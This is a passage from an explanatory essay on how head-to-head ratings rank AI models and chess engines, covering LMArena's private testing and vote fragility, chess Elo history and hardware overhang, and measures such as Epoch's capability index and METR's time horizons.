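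A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure. With 3,000 votes and 35 per cent ties, chance moves a rating by about 5 points in either direction, so the luckiest of 50 identical models should be rated about 11 or 12 points too high. This gain shrinks as new votes come in after the model's release, but on the November list 11 points would move a model from eighth place to third.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site by submitting the same model twice. It got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped. Two identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of a larger model got 1097 and 1059, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 3 per cent of the time.

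This second kind of gain doesn't disappear with more votes, because the chosen version really is better at winning votes. LMArena sees no problem with that, because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version that voters like best may not be the best at anything else, as happened with Llama 4.

Private tests also give a company examples of what visitors ask. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on 500 questions from the site. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5 per cent of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B. When 70 per cent of its training examples came from Arena, it won 49.9 per cent, a gain of about 200 Elo points. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. LMArena objected that an AI model had judged the answers, so the experiment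 didn't measure the effect on human votes. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can improve a lot at this kind of question without getting better at others.

Critics also complained that some models appeared much more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 per cent of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for a model from the small company Reka was 3.3 per cent. LMArena said that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. The two sides also gave different figures for the share of data that went to open models, mostly because they defined "open" differently. Singh and colleagues counted 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and 29.7 per cent for models with only open weights, a total of 38.6 per cent, which is close to LMArena's 40.9.

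LMArena agreed to mark retired models and to label scores from heavy private testing as provisional. Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keep a score from anonymous tests "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model, and require the released model to be identical to the one in any early public test. Companies may still test several private versions, and Arena gives the results only to them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

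### How many votes decide first place?

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader of a list. On a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, they needed to remove only two:

| Data | Who decided the results | Results | Removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | visitors | 57,477 | 2 |
| Chatbot Arena | an AI model | 49,938 | 9 |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | visitors | 10,501 | 18 |
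| Search Arena | visitors | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench (80 set questions) | experts | 3,355 | 92 |
| NBA basketball | final score | 109,892 | 17 |

The second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, lost both votes, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Although an unexpected loss lowers a rating more than an expected one, removing two such losses would raise the rating of a model with 5,000 votes by only about 0.3 points. The top two models must have been almost exactly level, so it is not surprising that removing two carefully chosen votes could swap them.

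The basketball row shows that a near-tie can be this fragile even when nobody disputes the results. MT-bench was more stable, perhaps because experts judged answers to carefully chosen questions. It also had only six models, so two were less likely to be nearly equal.

Deliberate interference is a bigger worry than accidental gaps in the data. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million changed the top ranks, and other work showing that an attacker can recognise which model wrote an answer. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that any list using the Bradley–Terry model can be manipulated, even when its organisers act in good faith. Cheating is possible on CCRL too, but someone who doubts an engine's result can rerun the match.

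Arena removes votes in which a visitor tried to find out a model's name, and since September 2025 it has also removed votes from people with highly unusual voting patterns. It now gives each model a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst place that the margins of error allow. If every margin on the November list were 6 points either way, Gemini 4 Carbon's spread would be first to second, and the spread for Claude Opus 5.5, in fifth place, would be third to thirteenth.

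### Opponents, copies and circles

Arena partly corrects for the kind of uneven schedule that can distort engine ratings. Since July 2025 it has given less weight to votes on pairs of models that meet often and more to votes on pairs that rarely meet. If the weights made every pairing count equally, the ratings would no longer depend on how often each pair met. Arena notes that this weighting widens the ratings' margins of error. It also can't supply results for pairs of models that never met.

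Equal weight doesn't solve the problem of near-copies either. If a company has eight versions of a model on the list, each counts as a separate opponent for the other models. In November, Claude models held eight of the top 15 places. As on engine lists, near-copies matter only where the Elo formula mispredicts results.

Bakshi and colleagues found that leaderboard ratings mispredict votes between versions of the same model. These votes were more lopsided than the ratings implied, as if the rating gap were 1.37 times as large. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of 7,797 decisive votes, which corresponds to a lead of 105 points. Their results against the same other models implied 60.3 per cent, or 73 points.

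One explanation is that two similar answers differ in only a few details, so a small improvement is easy to notice. When the answers are very different, the voter's taste matters more. The effect was weaker in a smaller set of votes from 2025, and correcting for it hardly changed the order of the list. The effect matters most to a company comparing a new version of its model with the old one. Votes between the two versions can exaggerate how much the new one will gain against other models, much as self-play did for Stockfish 11 in Kominek's experiment.

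Circular results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, seem to matter little on Arena. Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models that allow such results predicted new votes almost no better than ordinary ratings did. But the votes combine all kinds of questions, so one language model could still rank above another on coding and below it on poetry.

### Do the ratings of unchanged models move?

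In spring 2026 CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 1502 with extended thinking and 1501 without it, each with a margin of error of 6 points. In November their ratings were 1503 and 1496, assuming the version now labelled "High" was previously labelled "thinking". The changes, +1 and −5, are within those margins and similar in size to those on CCRL's Fischer random list. We can't infer much about the leaderboard's other ratings from two versions of one model.

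Changes in the method can have a much larger effect. In April 2025, Llama 4's experimental version had 1417 points under the ordinary formula but only 1307 with style control. It fell just three places, so the other leading models must also have lost many points. Style control became the default in May 2025, so ratings joined across that date may show a break like the one that CCRL's 100-point cut caused in 2012.

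Arena has recalculated its ratings several times since:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Less weight for frequent battles; stricter removal of repeated questions and attempts to identify models |
| September 2025 | Removal of votes from people with unusual voting patterns |
| January 2026 | More consistent filtering of all votes |
| May 2026 | Addition of votes from ordinary chats, with two new corrections |

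The July 2025 change removed about 10 per cent of votes as repeats. Arena says the January revision had little effect on rankings, although models with few votes could move more.

In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats with one model, 10 per cent of which it had been turning into comparisons between two. It added these votes gradually, going back to March. The questions were longer and harder, and more of them were about coding. Visitors also favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier answers in the conversation, so Arena added a correction for each. Because none of these votes are ties, adding them should widen the gaps between ratings even if the models stay the same, though Arena expected scores to shift only slightly.

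Singh and colleagues found that the questions on Arena had already been changing, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. A chess list would change in a similar way if it gradually replaced ordinary openings with shuffled starting positions. A model that stays in the comparisons meets the new questions, but a retired one keeps a rating based mostly on the old ones. They found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though Arena had officially listed only 47 of those as retired. In their simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. They didn't measure how often this has happened on the real list.

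Testers also can't easily tell whether a language model has changed. They can keep a copy of an engine version, but many companies run their language models on their own servers and can alter them. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a hobbyist's chart, tracks ratings over time to help people spot models that have become worse without an announcement. But Arena calculates one rating from all of a model's votes, as if the model never changed, so a recent decline would show up slowly. A rating could also fall because of new questions or a revised formula.

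Outsiders can check some of this because LMArena has published some of the votes and the program that calculates the ratings. Huang, Bakshi and their colleagues all used public votes, so they didn't have to rely on LMArena's own analysis. The published data still doesn't include the private test results.

### Ratings for finished work

On some leaderboards, judges compare complete products instead of chat answers. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), AI agents build browser games. A participant plays two games made for the same task, without knowing which agent made which, and votes for the better one. This is closer to how a customer would judge the work, because a game with good-looking code may be no fun to play.

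The voter can also choose "both bad", but the calculation treats this as a tie, with half a win for each side. Two unplayable games therefore affect the ratings the same way as two excellent ones. The votes contain some information about whether the work is good enough, but the ratings don't reflect it.

*3D GameDev Arena* has no anchor. It converts its fitted ratings into each agent's average expected win rate against the others. This score is easy to understand but depends on which other agents take part. Suppose agent A beats agent B, the only other agent, 64 per cent of the time, so that A's score is 64. If a new agent then joins and beats A 76 per cent of the time, A's score falls to 44, the average of 64 and 24, even though A's games are as good as before.

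Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Elo rating for professional work based on OpenAI's GDPval tasks. A judge compares two models' work on the same task. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of 100 points would mean that the judge prefers the higher-rated model's work in 64 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the work a client could use, or how much better it is.

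Expert judges are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an AI model as the judge. They can also save money by comparing every model with one common opponent instead of with all the others. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* tested this shortcut with different opponents. For twelve of them, the shortcut ordered 95 to 98 per cent of model pairs the same way as a full set of AI-judged comparisons, but only 71 to 77 per cent the same way as Arena's human voters. A middling opponent works best, because a very strong or very weak one wins or loses almost every comparison, so its results do little to distinguish the other models.

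For longer tasks, Arena no longer relies on votes alone. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, also records what happens while a model works, such as whether the user downloads the files it produces or has to correct it. One of its scores now measures how often the model's commands fail. This failure rate doesn't depend on which other models are on the list, but it does depend on what counts as a failure. When Arena revised that definition in October, many models' scores changed.

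## Can relative ratings track or forecast AI progress over years?

Computer chess has one of the longest numerical records of progress in AI. Estimates of the best programs' ratings go back to the 1960s, and for most of that time they rose by a similar amount each year. Forecasters have used this record to study how fast AI improves, and sometimes to predict when it would reach a given level.

### Fifty points a year

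In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) collected ratings of the top chess programs from archived copies of the CCRL, CEGT and SSDF lists, estimates for famous early machines, and a 1994 article by L. Stephen Coles. Grace found that the best programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Coles's figure was about 40 points a year since 1960.

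Grace thought that faster hardware might account for half of the gain, but called the estimates very noisy. One estimate was based on a change in 2008, when SSDF moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. Ratings rose by 120 points on average. Grace used CCRL's ratings to estimate how much the extra cores and the operating system had added, and subtracted both, which left 0 to 30 points for the doubling of speed. Forum users usually estimated that a doubling adds 60 points. If speed doubled every 18 months, 0 to 60 points per doubling means that hardware contributed between 0 and 80 per cent of the yearly gain.

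The rating lists were also a source of error. Grace saw a large jump in 2008 and then no progress. The ratings of CEGT's top engines had all dropped by about 200 points in 2012, which Grace thought couldn't be a real decline because the 2011 software still existed. Banks told Grace that recent jumps on CCRL's list were probably due to experiments with its rating methods. Both groups had lowered all their ratings in 2012, CCRL by 100 points and CEGT by 200, which caused at least part of the plateau. A forecaster who relied on the last five years of data would have concluded that chess programs had stopped improving.

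The top rating on SSDF's list was 3558 in July 2020, according to Grace in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. It was 1631 in 1984, so it rose by an average of 54 points a year.

*Historic trends in chess AI*, by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in SSDF's top year-end rating from 1984 to 2018. It assumed a straight-line trend and measured each jump in years of ordinary progress. No jump was worth ten years. The 2008 jump was worth four, but SSDF's new computers caused part of it. AI Impacts took the ratings from Wikipedia and did not verify them. A chart of one list also has the faults of that list. For example, SSDF lowered all its ratings by 100 points in 2000, which removed about two years of progress from the record.

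A straight line on such a chart doesn't show how much computing power the gains required. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examined chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement in these fields. In each field, steady gains required exponential growth in computing power. The gain of 50 points a year therefore depended on computers getting faster at a steady percentage rate, and anyone who extends the line is also forecasting that this will continue.

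### Did the trend predict Deep Blue?

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov was rated about 2850. Grace puts the best programs of 1980 at around 2000, which allows a rough check of when different trends would have reached Kasparov's level:

| Starting point | Points a year | Rating in 1997 | Year it reaches 2850 |
|---|---|---|---|
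| Best programs, 2000 in 1980 | 50 | 2850 | 1997 |
| Best programs, 2000 in 1980 | 40 | 2680 | 2001 |
| SSDF's home computers, 1631 in 1984 | 50 | 2281 | 2008 |

The first row fits perfectly, but its rate of 50 points a year comes from Grace, who published it 16 years after the match. Coles's rate of 40 was available in 1994 and would have given a date four years too late. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did make this kind of forecast well in advance. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he extended the trend in computer chess and expected a computer to beat the best human players by 2000. Extending the rating trend therefore predicted the match to within a few years, which is good for a forecast made seven years ahead.

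The last row shows how such a forecast could go wrong. SSDF rated programs on ordinary computers, and those programs did not pass the top humans until about 2005. Deep Blue had 480 chips designed for chess. A forecaster could not have predicted from SSDF's ratings that IBM would build such a machine.

Chess was also an unusually easy case to forecast. The best human's rating, which computers had to match, hardly changed, and the forecast was about the result of a chess match, which is what chess ratings are used to predict. Even then, the exact year was partly luck, because the match would have ended 3–3 if Kasparov had drawn the last game.

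### New software on old computers

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task and only the algorithms are missing. Hippke ran about 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8, slower copies of it and older engines, varying the number of positions Stockfish could search. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level, a rating of 2850, with about as much computing power as a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994. With better software, a desktop computer could therefore have matched the IBM supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997.

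A year later Hippke repeated the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). This time the starting point was Stockfish 8's CCRL rating of 3302, at about 17.5 million positions a move. Hippke had Stockfish play a copy of itself with half as much time, subtracted the difference from the rating, and halved the time again. These are some of the steps:

| Positions per move | Rating | Loss from the last halving |
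|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3097 | 108 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

By this measure, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer of 1997. The engines of the time did not reach it on home computers until about 2006, so the overhang was roughly ten years. Hippke said the first experiment had implied about 15 years. The two experiments matched computing speeds to years in different ways, which probably explains most of the difference.

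The table is also less exact than it looks. The early steps had only 100 games each, so even with many draws their margins of error would be 30 to 40 points, as large as the losses themselves. Kasparov's 2850 comes from FIDE's list and Stockfish's 3302 from CCRL's, and the two lists have different zero points. Around Kasparov's level, halving the computing power lowers the rating by about 100 points, so a 100-point mismatch between the lists would move the result by only one halving, or roughly a year and a half of hardware progress.

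A chain of matches between copies of one engine can also exaggerate the value of computing power, as it did in Kominek's experiment. If it did so here, slower hardware weakened Stockfish less than the table shows, and the overhang was longer than ten years.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the opposite test, running old engines on new hardware, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). Hippke did this in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast over those eight years, and an eightfold increase in computing power raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points.

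The gap between the two versions was 379 points on CCRL's list and 631 in the developers' own tests. Hippke divided the 189 points gained from hardware by each of these gaps and concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 per cent of progress. But both gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they measure software progress alone. Total progress is the software gap plus the 189 points, so hardware's share is 23 to 33 per cent.

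We can use the 32-fold figure to calculate hardware's share without choosing between the two gaps. Software was worth five doublings of computing power and hardware provided three, so hardware's share was three eighths, or 38 per cent. All these games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the shares could differ in slower games.

### Bets on first place

Forecasts about language models often use rankings. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people can bet on which company will have the top-rated model on Arena's text list on a given date. If a contract costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if Google is first, traders think Google has about a 70 per cent chance.

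To win such a bet, a trader has to judge which companies will release models before the deadline, how much voters will like them, and how Arena will calculate their scores. The choice of list can also matter, since Llama 4's experimental version ranked second without style control and fifth with it. Knowing these things is useful to an investor but gives very little information about the pace of progress. A bet on Google pays the same whether its model leads by one point or by 100, and some company will be first even in a month when no model has improved.

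A bet on whether the top rating will pass 1550 looks more like a forecast of progress, but Arena can move the ratings by revising its method. Style control took 110 points off the same Llama 4 model. A better bet would be on how often voters will prefer the best model of 2028 to a particular open-weight model from 2026, with the kind of questions fixed in advance. The result would then depend on how much better the new model was, and the zero point of the list wouldn't matter.

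### Fixed tests fill up

The best argument for relative ratings is that fixed tests become too easy. Epoch AI says that nearly all the leading models tend to score close to 100 per cent on a benchmark within one to three years. Chess ratings don't have this problem because testers can always add a stronger opponent.

Scores on recent tests have approached the maximum even faster than forecasters expected. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who was more optimistic about its progress than most forecasters, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, would be 32 per cent by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), he reported that models had reached 94 per cent by September.

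ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules a player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. These are the results of two OpenAI models released since then:

| Model | Released | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
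| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapted setup preserves a model's reasoning between requests, while the standard setup preserves only the notes the model saves. With the adapted setup, scores nearly reached the maximum within about six months, and the newer model had only a tenth of a percentage point left to gain. The two models' scores still differ under the standard setup, but changing the setup affects the score far more than changing the model.

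Head-to-head ratings still need tasks hard enough to tell the models apart. If two models both solve every puzzle, every comparison is a tie and the ratings can't separate them. A stronger chess opponent makes the game harder, but a language model that repairs a program doesn't make the next repair harder for its rival, so someone has to find tasks that one model can do and the other can't. Relative ratings make it easier to replace the tasks, because a list can keep the same scale, but comparisons over years then depend on how well testers hold that scale steady.

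### Frozen opponents

One way to track progress over years is to keep an old player unchanged and have every new one play it. Next Chess Move does this with Stockfish 15, and the build of 1 September 2026 led it by 131 points. This lead doesn't depend on where a rating list sets its zero point. Using it to measure progress assumes only that the hardware, openings and time control stay the same, and that a gain against Stockfish 15 reflects a gain against other opponents.

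But a frozen opponent is also a fixed test, and engines eventually reach the maximum score against it. When Hippke played Stockfish against Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, Stockfish won all 1,000 games. Hippke quoted ratings of 2415 for Rebel, on a 1990s computer, and 3544 for Stockfish 13, a gap of 1,129 points. He expected one draw in about 2,200 games, although the Elo formula gives one in about 330 for that gap. The match shows that Stockfish is much stronger but not by how much, since an even stronger engine would get the same score.

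Testers therefore need to choose new reference players and match them against the old ones before the old ones lose every game. Many such links between players of different kinds and strengths help, because chains of self-play can badly distort ratings, as Kominek found. Christiano likewise suggested checking matches between old and new engines against a third engine. A whole-database fit can then combine the results. Extra links reduce errors from a bad chain, but the fit still assumes that one number per player can predict every pairing.

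Old players can also be hard to run. Hippke wanted to test the 1997 version of the engine Fritz but found no way to connect it to modern testing software. The problem is worse for language models, which companies often withdraw. When METR (2026) changed its tests in January, it retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some were no longer available, and others, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the software that connects a model to its tools.

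Arena's anchor, Mixtral 8x7B, avoids the first of these problems because anyone can download it. If Mixtral still has its old rating of 1114, Gemini 4 Carbon should get 92 per cent of the votes against it. A model rated another 400 points higher would get 99 per cent, and Mixtral would then be nearly useless as a direct opponent.

### Perfect play as zero

A rating scale has a natural fixed point if a perfect player is available. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used this for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks by self-play on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. The snapshots played 1,024 games per pair, and Jones fitted Elo ratings to the results. The best snapshots then played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these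 sizes, and Jones set MoHex's rating to zero.

A rating of −200 on this scale shows how far a player is from the best possible play, which a rating of 3650 on CCRL's list does not. Adding stronger players can't change where the scale ends. The best networks scored about 50 per cent against MoHex, so their ratings were about zero and they had no further progress to make.

Jones's ratings also gave good forecasts. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computing power raised a network's rating by about 500 points. Each step up in board size required about seven times as much computing power for perfect play. Trends from the smaller boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the errors shrank as Jones included more board sizes. These forecasts were about computing power rather than dates, and they covered one training method in a game with very simple rules,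 but they show that Elo ratings can follow a trend regular enough to extend.

Jones stopped at 9×9 because MoHex can't play perfectly on larger boards. In chess, perfect play is known only for positions with few pieces. A game starts with 32, and the tablebases for up to seven take up 140 terabytes. For most work people want AI to do, such as writing a program or a report, nobody can say what perfect play would be. Anchoring ratings to a perfect player also doesn't help if the Elo model fits the game results badly. Jones says Elo's central limitation is its assumption that players don't beat each other in a circle.

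### Rating the moves

If perfect play can't be computed, a strong engine's evaluations can be used to judge moves instead. Ken Regan and Guy Haworth did this in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), comparing each move a player chose with the engine's evaluations of the possible moves. Stronger players choose the best move more often and make fewer large mistakes. Regan and Haworth used many games by players with known ratings to work out what pattern of choices to expect at each level. They could then estimate a player's rating from the moves alone.

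Scoring moves with a chess engine allows comparisons between players who never met. It can also reveal rating drift, because the engine scores a move from 1975 and one from 2010 in the same way. Regan used this kind of analysis to find that a given human rating has meant about the same quality of play since the early 1970s.

The method assumes that the judge is much better than the player. That holds for humans and for today's general language models. Epoch AI's chess puzzles work on a similar principle, with Stockfish supplying the correct move. But move ratings can't reliably measure progress at the top of CCRL's list, where the best available judge is Stockfish with more time. If a new engine finds a better move than the judge does, the method counts it as a mistake. A player given simple positions will also make fewer errors than an equally good one given complicated positions.

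### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the idea of a rating to tests with fixed answers. A benchmark takes the place of the opponent, and its difficulty takes the place of the opponent's rating. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. A model scores 50 per cent when C equals D, just as equal chess players do. If every benchmark had the same slope, this would be the Elo formula in different units.

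A benchmark's slope shows how sharply it separates models. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Going from 20 to 80 per cent takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI, so a steeper benchmark saturates sooner.

The index solves the problem of saturated tests, where models already score near the maximum, by combining easy and hard benchmarks. Early models have scores on the easy ones, recent models have scores on the hard ones, and models that took both link the two. Epoch doesn't need to collect votes, or to rerun an old model once its scores are recorded. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, although the calculation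 used no dates.

Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index. It needs two anchors because the formula doesn't determine the zero point or the size of a point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the 20 points between them represent about 14 months of progress. Like Elo, the index has no maximum. An old model's score may shift slightly when new results arrive because Epoch fits all the scores at once, a weakness the index shares with CCRL's ratings.

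The index assumes that one number describes a model's ability well enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same overall score despite their very different strengths. Epoch says a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. Developers can also raise their models' scores by training for the benchmarks in the index.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that Elo's scale has a real meaning, the chance of winning, only for contests against others. The distances on Epoch's scale depend on the statistical model, much as the distances between IQ scores do, so a gain from 140 to 150 need not be as large an improvement as one from 130 to 140. The index is still a reasonable way to rank models across several years, but it is weaker evidence that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

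### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a unit from outside AI, the time a task takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has AI models try the same tasks, and fits a curve of each model's chance of success against human time. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which its fitted chance of success falls to 50 per cent.

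GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, measured by how long tasks take people. Models usually finish tasks several times faster. GPT-5's chance of success also varied among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In rating terms, each METR task is an opponent whose strength depends on how long people take to complete it instead of on game results, so a new model can't change it. A length of time is also meaningful on its own, unlike an Arena rating of 1527. But the people in METR's tests were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

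The time-horizon method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

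Errors in the human times affect the length of METR's time horizons more than their doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves rose by 28 to 47 per cent when the analysis included people's failed attempts. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

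Forecasts can differ even when the trend is stable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and allows that the recent pace may have been faster. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too low. However, METR's estimate had a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

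Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the time horizon. That pace would multiply the horizon by 64 over two years, compared with 16 at two doublings a year. The Epoch index supports the faster pace. When it launched, a gain of about five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, so the 20 points between its two anchors represent about four doublings in 14 months. This only partly confirms the pace, because both measures test similar skills and could share errors.

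METR's time-horizon tests also saturate as models improve. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. A separate set of tasks measures the time horizon of models when they don't write out their reasoning. Its developers' median forecast was that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, and reports that the model has nearly saturated the test.

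*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The researchers had to score the designs themselves because a program can't mark such work.
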